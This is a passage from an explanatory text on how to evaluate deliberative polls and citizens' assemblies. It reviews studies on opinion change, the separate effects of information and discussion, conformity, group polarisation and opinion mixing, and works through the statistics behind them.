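A further difficulty is that the Manchester quiz score measures how much people knew at the end of the weekend rather than how much they had learned. Luskin and colleagues used it because people who already know a lot can learn plenty without improving on a seven-question quiz, so the measured gain may be misleading. But they report that starting scores predicted opinion change about as well as final scores did. Well-informed people may therefore have changed their opinions more, whether or not they learned anything in Manchester. A better test would give the information to a randomly chosen part of the sample.

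### Europolis

Europolis had a better design than Manchester. The organisers surveyed 348 participants four times, and they surveyed a control group of 729 non-participants at the beginning and end of the same period. Participants' support for fighting climate change even at some cost to the economy rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the control group's rose by 0.24, so comparing only participants' answers before and after would have overstated the effect. On immigration, participants became 0.32 points more favourable, while the control group barely changed. These changes are real but modest for three days of discussion.

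Sanders then looked for what had caused the changes of opinion. He reweighted the participants to match the control group on gender, education and interest in politics, and the effects remained. He could not rule out that people willing to give up a weekend are easier to persuade. Among the participants, he tested whether opinion change was associated with gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure from the small group, or how useful people had found the experts, politicians, documents and informal conversations. Across eight attitudes this gave 72 estimates, of which he counted four as significant, when three or four would be expected by chance. Using the final knowledge score instead of the gain, as in Manchester, did not explain the changes any better.

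Sanders himself suggests that the event as a whole may have influenced participants' opinions. The organisers of deliberative polls tend to be liberal-minded academics, and participants may absorb their outlook even when the organisers try to be neutral. Sanders points out that participants also came to feel more European and to think better of the EU, although the agenda was immigration and climate change. Comparing small groups cannot detect such an influence, because every group was exposed to it. He proposes running otherwise identical events with a different ethos, which would test this directly.

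His null results are weaker evidence than they may look. The quiz had only six questions, and a participant might be persuaded by a fact it did not cover. New information can also push people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel out in an average.

In *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, Smets and Isernia used the same data to compare three explanations of people's attitudes: general political awareness, knowledge, and predispositions, which are longer-standing leanings such as prejudice against immigrants or a sense of being European. Predispositions were by far the best predictor, and knowledge made a negligible difference. Deliberation strengthened the link between attitudes and predispositions on immigration but weakened it on the EU and climate change.

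Some of this strength probably comes from the similarity of the questions. Smets and Isernia measured predispositions on immigration by asking, among other things, whether immigration increases crime, and then used the answers to predict whether people saw immigrants as a cultural or economic threat. Answers to such similar questions would almost certainly correlate. The finding that deliberation strengthened the link is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Participants may have worked out which policies fit their values, which many theorists would welcome, or they may have used the new material to defend what they already felt.

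### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Holding one survey at the end and asking participants whether the event had changed their views would be much cheaper. *Awareness of opinion change* (Himmelroos and Christensen, 2024) tests whether this works, using two Finnish events, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after each event, and also said whether their position had changed. At each event, between 70 and 80 per cent said it had not.

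Participants' reports of whether they had changed their opinions matched the survey results poorly. The correlation between reporting a change and switching sides on the policy questions was 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. People whose views had become more extreme were less likely than others to report a change. Himmelroos and Christensen conclude that participants are mostly unaware of having revised their opinions, though they have some awareness when they switch sides.

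This may be slightly too harsh on the participants. Someone who was against immigration and is now firmly against it could reasonably say that her position has not changed. And if part of the measured movement is random, participants could not have noticed that part. One of the study's three measures was also bound to match participants' answers poorly, because it counted moves in one direction as positive and in the other as negative, while participants were asked only whether they had moved.

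Asking participants "Did this event change your mind?" cannot replace asking the policy questions twice. An organiser who relied on it would have missed the people who hardened their views. If participants often cannot tell that their views have moved, their accounts of why they changed, such as ratings of which speaker or document clarified their thinking, also deserve little weight. Sanders had to rely on such ratings for part of his analysis.

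### How long the changes last

In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Many Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals, and on 20 of those 26 the two parties' averages moved significantly closer together. The organisers also surveyed a control group of 844, whose opinions hardly changed.

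Most of this had faded ten months later, in July 2020. The organisers combined the 26 proposals into a single left-to-right score, and participants had moved back so far on it that their overall change no longer differed clearly from the control group's.

A year after the event, however, the two groups planned to vote very differently. Participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. The organisers attribute the gap to a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely, had more confidence in their political opinions, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That last difference appeared only at the ten-month survey, and in Manchester, too, general political knowledge rose only by the later follow-up. Uneven dropout does not seem to explain the voting gap, since the differences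 in background between the groups stayed stable across surveys. But it is harder to show that the awakening caused the gap, because people who follow campaigns closely differ from others in many ways, as the attentive participants did in the example above.

Whether fading matters depends on the purpose of the event. Luskin and colleagues regard persistence as secondary, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while they are informed, and they soon stop being so in everyday life. A government that wants advice can use the answers from the last day, but one that hopes to reduce polarisation permanently would find the Dallas figures disappointing.

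Fading alone is also weak evidence of why people first changed their opinions. They may have yielded to the group and then returned to their own view at home, or forgotten the facts, or heard a year of campaigning from the other side. Repeating the factual questions at the follow-up narrows this down a little, because forgetting can be ruled out if people still know the facts but have returned to their old opinions.

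The organisers have since repeated the format at state level. *America in One Room*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a 2025 event in Pennsylvania with 175 participants and a control group of 502 who answered the same questionnaires. The lab's announcement, *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, says the questionnaire covered 65 policy proposals. With that many proposals and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, about three would appear to show a change even if nobody's opinion had moved. An evaluator should therefore name the few proposals that matter most before the first survey, and report the others alongside them.

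## Separating the effect of information from the effect of discussion

Everyone at the Manchester poll read the briefing, heard the experts and joined a small-group discussion. The organisers could compare people who learned a lot with people who learned little, but they could not tell what effect the briefing would have had on its own. Measuring that requires giving the briefing to some people who then do not discuss it.

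### What each comparison shows

Suppose the town with the second-home tax recruits 300 residents and divides them at random into three arms of 100. All three arms answer both surveys. Between the surveys, the survey-only arm receives nothing, the information-only arm receives the briefing, and the discussion arm receives the same briefing and then meets to discuss it.

| | Support before | Support after | Change |
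|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| Information only | 40% | 49% | +9 |
| Information and discussion | 40% | 61% | +21 |

Subtracting one arm's change from another's gives three effects:

- reading the briefing: 9 − 3 = 6 points
- discussing it as well: 21 − 9 = 12 points
- the whole event: 21 − 3 = 18 points

An organiser who surveyed only the people at the meeting would have reported 21 points. The subtraction works because residents were assigned to the arms at random. If they had chosen for themselves, the meeting might have attracted the people most ready to change their minds.

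The 3 points in the survey-only arm could come from outside events, such as a newspaper story about empty houses. They could also come from panel conditioning, where answering one survey changes how people answer the next, perhaps because the questions prompted them to look something up. The town could separate the two by surveying a fresh sample only at the end. If 42 per cent of that sample support the tax, outside events account for 2 of the 3 points and panel conditioning for the other one. In the published version of their New Haven study, Farrar and colleagues call it conceivable but implausible that the first interview alone explains the changes seen in deliberative polls. They are probably right about a change of 20 points, but less obviously so about a change of 2 or 3.

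The survey-only arm matters just as much when the outcome is convergence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online deliberative polls, with samples of 6,342 and 1,529 people across 32 countries. Opinions consistently converged in the survey-only arms, while among people who deliberated they converged on some issues and diverged on others. Random error of the same size in the first and second surveys would leave the spread of opinions about the same, so something else must have narrowed it in the survey-only arms. For instance, people may have picked fewer extreme answers the second time. An organiser with no survey-only arm could easily have credited the discussions with convergence that happened without them.

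These differences are less precise than they look in the table, because each one combines the random error of two arms. If about a third of the people in each arm switch sides in either direction, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 12-point difference is roughly 16 points either way, so the true effect of discussion could be zero. With 400 people in each arm, the margin would be about 8 points.

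The 12 points also measure only what discussion adds for people who have already read the briefing. Discussion without a briefing might have a smaller effect if nobody knew that inherited houses are exempt, or a larger one if one neighbour knew and told the others.

### New Haven: two topics in random order

Organisers dislike including an information-only arm because some of the people they recruit never get to deliberate. Farrar and colleagues avoided this problem in March 2002, when they ran a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. They interviewed 1,032 people, of whom 133 came for the weekend. The two topics were whether the local airport should expand and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new commercial development. Everyone who agreed to attend received briefing materials on both.

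The organisers randomly divided the participants into 16 small groups. Eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue-sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight took the topics in the reverse order. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. On Sunday all the groups returned to both topics. Participants answered the same questions in the first interview, after the first session and at the end.

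The middle survey is the most important because by then everyone had received the same invitation and briefings and had deliberated for one session, half on revenue-sharing and half on the airport. The people who had discussed only the airport serve as the comparison group for revenue-sharing, and vice versa. This also removes part of Sanders's worry about Europolis, that participants absorb the organisers' general outlook, because both halves of the sample were exposed to it. It does not remove the influence of the particular experts who spoke in each session.

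Farrar and colleagues measured attitudes by subtracting one rating from another. Participants rated each policy from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The main revenue-sharing index is the average rating of two voluntary forms of sharing, one by agreement between towns and one with state incentives, minus the rating of full local control. It runs from −1 to 1, so someone who averages 0.75 on voluntary sharing and gives local control 0.25 scores 0.5. A second index compares voluntary with compulsory sharing in the same way, and the airport index compares expanding the service with ending it.

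| Change from first interview to middle survey | Had discussed the topic | Had not yet discussed it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward voluntary sharing, away from local control | 0.313 | −0.012 | 0.325 |
| Toward voluntary sharing, away from compulsory sharing | 0.085 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Toward ending airport service, away from expanding it | 0.168 | 0.085 | 0.083 |

The working paper's text swaps the figures for the two halves of the sample, 0.313 and −0.012, but its results table gives them correctly. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, confirms that the people who had discussed revenue-sharing were the ones whose views changed.

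On the choice between sharing and local control, the session moved people by 0.325, about a sixth of the scale, while the briefing and several weeks' notice had not moved them. The standard errors in the working paper imply a margin of about 0.15 either way. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because that calculation treats participants as independent, and the views of people in the same group may have shifted together. The results from the afternoon onward support the finding. The half that turned to revenue-sharing that afternoon moved by 0.318 over the rest of the weekend, compared with 0.090 for the half that had already discussed it, and the two halves ended at almost the same position.

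The other two differences are not statistically significant. On compulsory sharing, the gap between the halves became clear only after the middle survey. That later comparison is harder to interpret because everyone discussed both topics on Sunday.

On the airport question, participants who had not yet discussed it moved half as far as those who had. The difference was 0.083, with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so the middle survey alone cannot rule out a sizeable effect of discussion. But the half that discussed the airport in the afternoon did not move toward ending the service, and if anything moved slightly away from it. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on this topic came before the weekend, when participants were reading the briefing and talking to family and friends. Because of those conversations, that period does not isolate the effect of information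 either.

### Why the two topics differed

Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has less effect when people have already heard a lot about a topic. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue-sharing seven times. In the published version, they add that across seven deliberative polls, the more participants knew beforehand, the less their average opinions moved (a correlation of −0.61).

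The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation of that size across only seven polls could well be due to chance. It is also unclear how much of the newspaper coverage participants had taken in. At the first interview they answered 38.6 per cent of the airport questions and 25.4 per cent of the revenue-sharing questions correctly, while random guessing would have scored about 38 and 42 per cent. Two topics can also differ in many ways besides how well known they are.

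Scores for single-peakedness, which measure how well people's rankings of the options fit one common line, seem to support the same explanation. Between the first interview and the end of the weekend, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on revenue-sharing, but only from 0.77 to 0.81 on the airport. Discussion clearly played a part on revenue-sharing. By the middle survey, the score had risen from 0.47 to 0.78 among people who had discussed it and from 0.56 to 0.63 among those who had not. On the airport, the score rose more among people who had not discussed it.

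The working paper treats the airport's higher starting score as a sign that people's preferences on that topic were already well structured. But the lowest possible score was two-thirds for the airport, which had three options, and one-third for revenue-sharing, which had four. When the scores are rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1, the airport's score rose from 0.31 to 0.43 and revenue-sharing's from 0.28 to 0.70. Preferences on the two topics therefore started out about equally structured and differed mainly in how much they changed.

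### What participants learned in the sessions

Participants answered 36.8 per cent of eight factual questions correctly at the first interview and 59.1 per cent at the end. Most of the learning about revenue-sharing took place in the sessions. By the middle survey, people who had discussed the topic had improved from 23.5 to 64.0 per cent on its two questions, while people who had only received the briefing had improved from 27.3 to 33.6 per cent. On the airport questions, scores rose 15.6 points with discussion and 8.8 without. Each topic had only two questions, but the 34-point difference in gains on revenue-sharing is hard to dismiss.

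This is good news for anyone who hopes that deliberation works through learning. It also complicates the label "discussion effect", because the sessions evidently supplied a lot of information. Someone who came to support revenue-sharing may have been persuaded by a fact from the expert panel and hardly influenced by the small group. The New Haven study separates the effect of the sessions from that of the briefing, but it doesn't separate the effects of facts and conversation within the sessions. Farrar and colleagues list this among the questions they could not answer.

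### Ireland: sending the briefing to people who stay at home

We the Citizens, a pilot citizens' assembly held in Ireland in 2011, had a standard information-only arm. According to *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012), the organisers began with a telephone survey of 1,200 people. About 360 were willing to attend on a particular weekend. The organisers invited 160 of them, and 100 came. Another 250 were interested but could not commit to the weekend, and they agreed to receive some of the briefing papers instead. The organisers managed to reinterview 101 of them. They also interviewed 400 people twice without sending them anything, and a fresh sample of 500 only afterwards, which showed no sign that outside events had shifted opinion much.

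The papers for the information-only arm covered the topic of the Sunday morning session, which was whether Ireland should close its budget deficit by raising taxes or cutting spending. People at the assembly received the same papers, heard two experts and talked at tables of eight with a trained facilitator.

The largest change was in opposition to the sale of state assets, which rose from 49 to 91 per cent among the deliberators but fell from 53 to 49 per cent in the information-only arm and from 50 to 46 in the survey-only arm. Subtracting the information-only change gives an effect of 46 points. Among the deliberators, opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 per cent and support for water charges rose from 62 to almost 85. Neither changed significantly in the information-only arm.

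Support for cutting spending shows why the extra arms are worth paying for. It rose from 66 to 74 per cent among the deliberators, a statistically significant change that an organiser might have reported. But it also rose by 5 points in both the information-only and survey-only arms, so the estimated effect of reading is zero and that of attending the assembly is only 3 points.

Most of these tests measure whether each group changed, not whether one group changed more than another. A change can be significant in one group and just short of significance in the next even if the two changes are nearly the same size. O'Malley and colleagues did compare the groups directly on gross change, or how far people moved in either direction. It was larger among the deliberators on seven of the eight questions, but significantly larger on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees.

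Those were also two subjects on which both experts agreed, so it is quite possible that the deliberators followed the experts, whom the people at home had read but not heard in person. Seven out of eight is suggestive, but less so than if it had come from eight separate samples, because the same people answered all the questions.

The spread of answers fell on six of the eight questions among the deliberators and on three of the eight in each of the other arms. The fall was significant only for water charges and state assets. A fall on state assets was almost unavoidable, because a group in which 91 per cent agree has little spread left.

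The study's greatest weakness is that people were not randomly assigned to deliberate. On a scale from 1 to 7, the deliberators' initial interest in politics averaged 5.2, compared with 4.65 in the information-only arm and 4.2 in the survey-only arm. People with more interest in politics might have changed their minds more in any setting. The organisers also did not check whether people had read the papers, though O'Malley and colleagues think that those who agreed to a second interview probably had. If only half did, and reading moves support by 10 points, the information-only arm would show a change of 5 points. Subtracting that from the deliberators' change would wrongly attribute the other 5 points to discussion.

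### Surveying people between the phases

Researchers can avoid the expense of extra arms by surveying the same people between phases of an event. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, did this with the twelve Queensland jurors who considered the Bloomfield Track. The jurors answered questions at the start, after the information phase and after the formal discussion. Their attitudes changed far more during the information phase than during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", in which a person weighs the arguments privately and imagines what others would say.

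Opinions also changed most during the information phase in three later juries on wind farms in Scotland. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed the jurors at four points, adding one after a period of reflection. One jury met near an existing wind farm, one near a planned one and one in an area with neither. The size and direction of the changes differed between the juries.

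The Danish poll on the euro, with 364 participants, had a similar result. Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007) analysed it in *How deliberation makes better citizens*. According to O'Malley and colleagues, opinions changed more between recruitment and a second interview three weeks later, after participants had received the briefing, than over the weekend itself. However, the poll had no control group, interviewers did not use the same method each time, and a referendum was approaching. Danes who had never seen the briefing might also have changed their minds in those three weeks.

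In all these studies, participants receive information before they discuss it, so information has the first chance to change their minds. Suppose Elif drops her objection on Monday after reading that inherited houses are exempt. Tuesday's discussion cannot then change her mind on that point, even if hearing about the exemption from a neighbour would have persuaded her. The phases also overlap. As Thompson and colleagues note, jurors question witnesses and chat with one another during the information phase, so some of that phase's effect comes from discussion.

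The New Haven result conflicts with the jury results less than it seems to. In New Haven, nearly all of the effect on revenue-sharing came from the sessions rather than the briefing, but the experts appeared during those sessions. In Queensland, the witnesses appeared before the formal discussion. If hearing and questioning experts is what changes minds, both results make sense.

### Thinking it through alone

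If most of the effect of deliberation comes from people's private thinking, an organiser might save money by having them deliberate alone. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues tested this idea in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023) with constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The topic was immigration reform. Participants knew that the senators, who did not take part, would receive a report.

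The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In public deliberation, which 198 people completed, small groups watched short videos about three approaches to reform and discussed the pros and cons in a moderated text chat. In individual deliberation, 102 people went through a replica of these steps alone, on screens that would not advance until a set time had passed. In the information-only condition, another 102 had access to the same material but could skip it. Comparing the two solitary conditions shows how much it matters whether people engage with the material, which addresses the doubt about the Irish papers.

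Across 41 questions, grouped into nine outcomes, individual deliberation scored 3.3 percentage points higher than information alone, and public deliberation scored 5.8 points higher. Talking to others therefore added 2.5 points to what people gained by thinking the question through. Public deliberation's advantage over individual deliberation was largest for satisfaction with the session (10 points against 4), enthusiasm about the issue (9 against 3) and the sense of having learned or changed one's mind (9 against 5). On the factual quiz, however, individual deliberation raised scores by 7 points and public deliberation by only 4, although a difference that small could be due to chance. According to Minozzi and colleagues, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer's (2011) study of town halls with members of Congress, *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*, also found that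 preparation mattered more for knowledge than the event did.

None of the study's nine outcomes measures people's positions on immigration, which is a large gap for an evaluator interested in opinions. The closest outcome is whether people thought they had changed their minds, and Himmelroos and Christensen found that such impressions are poor evidence of actual change. The experiment shows that people enjoy talking and feel that it affected them, but it does not show that talking changed their views.

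The comparison between thinking and talking is also not quite fair. The group sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the solitary conditions took 10 to 20 minutes, so some of the 2.5 points may come from the extra time. Although the study assigned people at random, those who completed each condition were not a random selection. People in the discussion groups had to turn up at a fixed time, and 32 of those who did never finished the survey. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted the data until the three groups matched on party, age, education and other measured characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how reliably people keep appointments.

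Minozzi and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of public deliberation outweigh its benefits, and suggest that it may be most valuable for getting people to think at all. The small effects support that caution, but the study had no survey-only group, so it cannot show what effect the information itself had.

### Responding to arguments online

In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) used all three kinds of arm, with an even lighter form of deliberation. They randomly assigned 286 German citizens to read a general text about voting rights, read three arguments for and three against letting foreign residents vote, or read those arguments and respond to them.

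People who responded to the arguments ended up slightly less supportive of foreigners' voting rights than those who had read only the general text. The change occurred mainly among people who were already sceptical, which Maier and Bächtiger call a clarification effect. The same people could also name a wider range of arguments and connected opposing considerations better. So deliberation can improve people's reasoning without bringing their views closer together. Of the about 450 people recruited, 286 gave usable answers, so the results describe those willing to complete the study.

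Participants in that experiment never talked to one another. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes a British replication that adds live text discussion. Participants either receive the arguments or do not, and then do nothing further, reflect alone or discuss the question live, which makes six conditions.

The additional cells let researchers check whether discussion has the same effect with and without information. Suppose live discussion adds 12 points among people who have read the arguments and 4 among people who have not. The 8-point difference, called an interaction, comes from combining the two and can't be divided between information and discussion. A three-arm study includes that difference in the effect of discussion, so it can make discussion look more powerful than it is without information.

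### Arguments and pressure arrive together

Even a perfect three-arm study would not solve the neighbours' original problem of telling agreement based on evidence from conformity. People in the information-only arm read alone, so they miss both the arguments others would have made and the presence of the people making them. The 12 points that discussion added in the town's study might have come from a neighbour who explained the exemption clearly, or from people like Dan who noticed that nobody would meet their eye. Separating these effects takes other evidence, such as a secret ballot.

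An experiment in Geneva, also on political rights for foreigners, suggests that this is a practical concern. *Small Differences that Matter* (2014) compares discussions in which participants stated a position at the outset, did not state one, or reflected first. Opinions changed most when nobody had to take a position at the start. In that format, participants showed no measurable learning, the quality of the discussion was poor, and group influence was strongest. Subtracting the opinion change in an information-only arm from the change in that format would probably have produced the largest "discussion effect" of the three.

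A discussion effect of zero doesn't rule out conformity either. Good arguments against the tax might have moved people 8 points toward opposing it, while pressure from its supporters moved them 8 points back.

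## Testing for conformity inside the group

Comparing arms shows how much difference a meeting made. To test whether people conformed to the others in their small group, an evaluator needs to know who was in each group and how opinions changed within it.

### Homogenisation, polarisation and domination

Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of opinions within a small group. Polarisation is a move by the group's average toward whichever end of the scale it was already nearer. Domination is a move by the group's average toward the starting opinions of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, score all three on opinions that run from 0 to 1:

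- homogenisation = standard deviation before − standard deviation after
- polarisation = change in the group's average, positive if it moves toward the nearer end
- domination = change in the group's average, positive if it moves toward the advantaged members' starting average

Suppose Ana, Bruno, Chloe, Dan and Elif rate the second-home tax at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. After the discussion, Dan moves to 0.7 and Elif to 0.4. The standard deviation falls from 0.26 to 0.17, so homogenisation is 0.09. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so polarisation is 0.1. If only Ana and Bruno have degrees, domination by the better educated is also 0.1.

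The scores would be the same if Dan and Elif had moved because the clerk read out the clause on inherited houses, so one group can't show why people moved. Luskin and colleagues' argument depends on having many groups. If people mainly seek approval and avoid disagreement, each of the three movements should happen much more than half the time. If they mainly weigh arguments, some groups should draw together and others apart, and each movement should happen about half the time.

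They tested this on 21 deliberative polls, which gave 2,601 cases, each consisting of one small group's opinions on one issue.

| | Average score | Share of cases where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by higher earners | 0.000 | 48.5% |
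| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These changes are tiny. In a group of twenty with a typical spread, the standard deviation would fall by 0.015 if one person moved from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9. People did change their opinions, with individual answers moving by an average of 0.203. Luskin and colleagues published a one-page erratum in 2024, which anyone reusing the figures should check.

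The results are good evidence that strong conformity is not routine in deliberative polls. They are weaker evidence about mild conformity, because arguments that push a group's opinions apart can cancel out its effect. The polarisation score also tends to understate polarisation slightly, because a group whose true position is 0.5 but who scores 0.53 in the first survey will probably score closer to 0.5 in the second, and this counts as a move away from the nearer end of the scale.

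### Sunstein's law of group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that deliberation usually moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 8. A group whose median starts at 6 will usually move to 7, and one whose median starts at 3 will usually move to 2.

The first evidence came from an experiment on risk by a graduate student, James Stoner. He asked management students questions such as how likely a new company should be to succeed before someone leaves a secure job for it. Groups then had to agree on an answer. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their members had on average beforehand. When the students gave their private opinions again, 39 per cent had become more willing to take risks and 16 per cent more cautious. Later researchers found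 that groups that were cautious at the start became more cautious.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie found the same pattern in politics. They assembled groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

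Sunstein points out that simple conformity would pull people toward the middle of their group and leave its average where it was. He offers two other explanations for polarisation. One is social comparison, in which people want to hold the admired position at least as firmly as their neighbours do, and adjust when they discover where the others stand. The other is that the group draws on a limited pool of arguments. Suppose Ana, Bruno and Chloe each know two arguments for the tax that the others have not heard, and all three know the same argument against it. After they talk, each knows six arguments for and one against, and supports the tax more strongly. Nobody has yielded to anybody, but all three have heard a lopsided sample of the arguments. A high polarisation score can therefore come from an exchange of reasons, so it is not proof of social pressure.

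Deliberative polls differ from Stoner's experiment in ways that could prevent polarisation. Luskin and colleagues emphasise that organisers do not ask participants to reach a group decision, discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion, and both select participants and assign them to groups at random. Random assignment makes it less likely that everyone in a group leans the same way. Sunstein puts more weight on the balanced briefing, which supplies arguments that a one-sided group would not have produced. He also notes that some opinions in deliberative polls did grow more intense.

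All these explanations are plausible, but deliberative polls and the Colorado groups differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual features. If an organiser changes one of them, for instance by adding a joint recommendation at the end, the reassuring results may no longer apply.

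### Agreement without pooling what people know

A group can also agree sincerely, without pressure, and still miss most of the evidence its members hold. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks that divide information among members so that none of them can tell alone which option is best.

Suppose the neighbours have to choose between the tax and a limit on new holiday homes. All five know the same three points in favour of the tax. Ana, Bruno, Chloe and Dan each also know a different point in favour of the limit. If every point matters equally, the limit has the stronger case, by four points to three. But no neighbour knows more than one point in its favour, so all five arrive preferring the tax. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the tax unanimously, even in a secret ballot.

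Groups in such experiments tend to dwell on the information everyone already has, and they often choose the worse option. According to Sunstein's *Group Judgments*, people withhold what they know either because they take what others say as a sign that their own information is wrong or because they feel social pressure.

The homogenisation score would not reveal the problem, because the neighbours agreed from the start. A better check is to find out before the meeting which relevant facts only one member knows, then quiz the others on them afterwards. If Bruno still doesn't know Chloe's point about the limit, the group has not pooled its evidence, even if everyone agrees.

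### Opinion mixing

Measures of spread show how far apart people's ratings are, but not whether their ranking has changed. Suppose Ana, Bruno, Dan and Elif rate the tax at 8, 6, 3 and 1 out of 10. In one version of the evening, they end at 7, 6, 5 and 4, so their ratings are closer together and their ranking is unchanged. In another, they end at 5, 6, 4 and 7, and Elif, who was the most opposed, is now the most in favor. The spread falls by the same amount in both versions because the final ratings are the same four numbers.

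*Beyond Polarization*, by Mohak Goyal and colleagues at Stanford and Duke, calls the degree of such reshuffling opinion mixing. Goyal and colleagues associate the first version with conformity or a statistical drift toward the average, and the second with people who have reconsidered the issue. They measure mixing with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every pair of people:

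τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

Written out for n people, with x for the first rating and y for the second, this is

τ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ sign(xₐ − x_b) × sign(yₐ − y_b)

where the sum covers each pair of people a and b once. The product of the two signs is 1 if the pair keeps its order and −1 if it reverses. In the first version all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, only Ana and Bruno stay ahead of Dan, and the other four pairs reverse, so τ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. A lower τ means more mixing.

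When ratings are whole numbers, many people give the same one. Goyal and colleagues break these ties by adding a small random amount to each person's ratings, using the same amount for that person in both surveys. Two people who tie in both surveys therefore count as keeping their order. If they tie in only one, whether they count as keeping it is random.

The data come from two Community Forums that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 forum covered bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, and the 2023 forum covered generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned people either to deliberate in small online rooms or only to answer the two surveys.

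| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, survey only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, survey only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

People who deliberated had a lower τ than people who only answered the survey twice on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. The effect is consistent but small. About 35 per cent of pairs reversed their order among people who only answered the survey (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38 per cent among those who deliberated (τ = 0.248), so deliberation reversed two or three extra pairs in every hundred.

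In 2022 the survey-only arm converged more than the deliberators did, so on the typical question the discussions left opinions slightly further apart than they would otherwise have been. Convergence like that in the survey-only arms may also explain part of the slight homogenisation in the 21 deliberative polls. If the variance in a group with a standard deviation of 0.25 falls by 6 or 7 per cent, the standard deviation falls by about 0.008, more than half of the 0.013 fall that Luskin and colleagues found.

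Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people with extreme opinions moved toward the average. They took the correlation between a person's starting opinion and the change in that opinion, then reversed the sign. In 2022 the result was 0.591 among the deliberators and 0.582 in the survey-only arm, so it is little evidence that deliberation softened extreme views. If everyone had answered at random both times, the result would have been about 0.71.

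### What a lower tau can and cannot show

Anything that makes people move by different amounts can lower τ, including random error, so the lower τ doesn't by itself show that people reconsidered the issue. Someone who ticks 6 one week and 4 the next without having thought about the question will change places with everyone who stayed at 5. The survey-only arm allows for this if such errors lower τ equally in both arms, but they may not. If discussion draws people's real opinions closer together, errors of the same size will reverse more pairs. That could have contributed to the result in 2023, when the spread of opinions fell more among the deliberators than in the survey-only arm, but it is a poor explanation for 2022, when the spread fell less among the deliberators.

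Conformity can lower τ too. Suppose five people start at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and social pressure brings them all to 6. Every pair is now tied, so chance decides the order within each pair and τ averages zero. Thorough mixing also gives an average of zero, so τ can't distinguish it from complete conformity.

Milder conformity can have a similar effect when people sit in different rooms. For example, the members of one room might start at 2, 8 and 8, with an average of 6, and the members of another at 1, 3 and 5, with an average of 3. Everyone then moves halfway to their own room's average without hearing any arguments.

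| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First room | 2, 8, 8 | 4, 7, 7 |
| Second room | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

Within each room, everyone keeps the same rank. Across rooms, the person who started at 2 overtakes the one who started at 3 and ties with the one who started at 5. Of the 15 pairs, 13 keep their order, one reverses and one becomes tied, so τ is (13 − 1)/15, or 0.8. Conformity alone has lowered τ by 0.2. The gaps between the arms in the Meta forums were about 0.05, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the real answers also contain a lot of random error.

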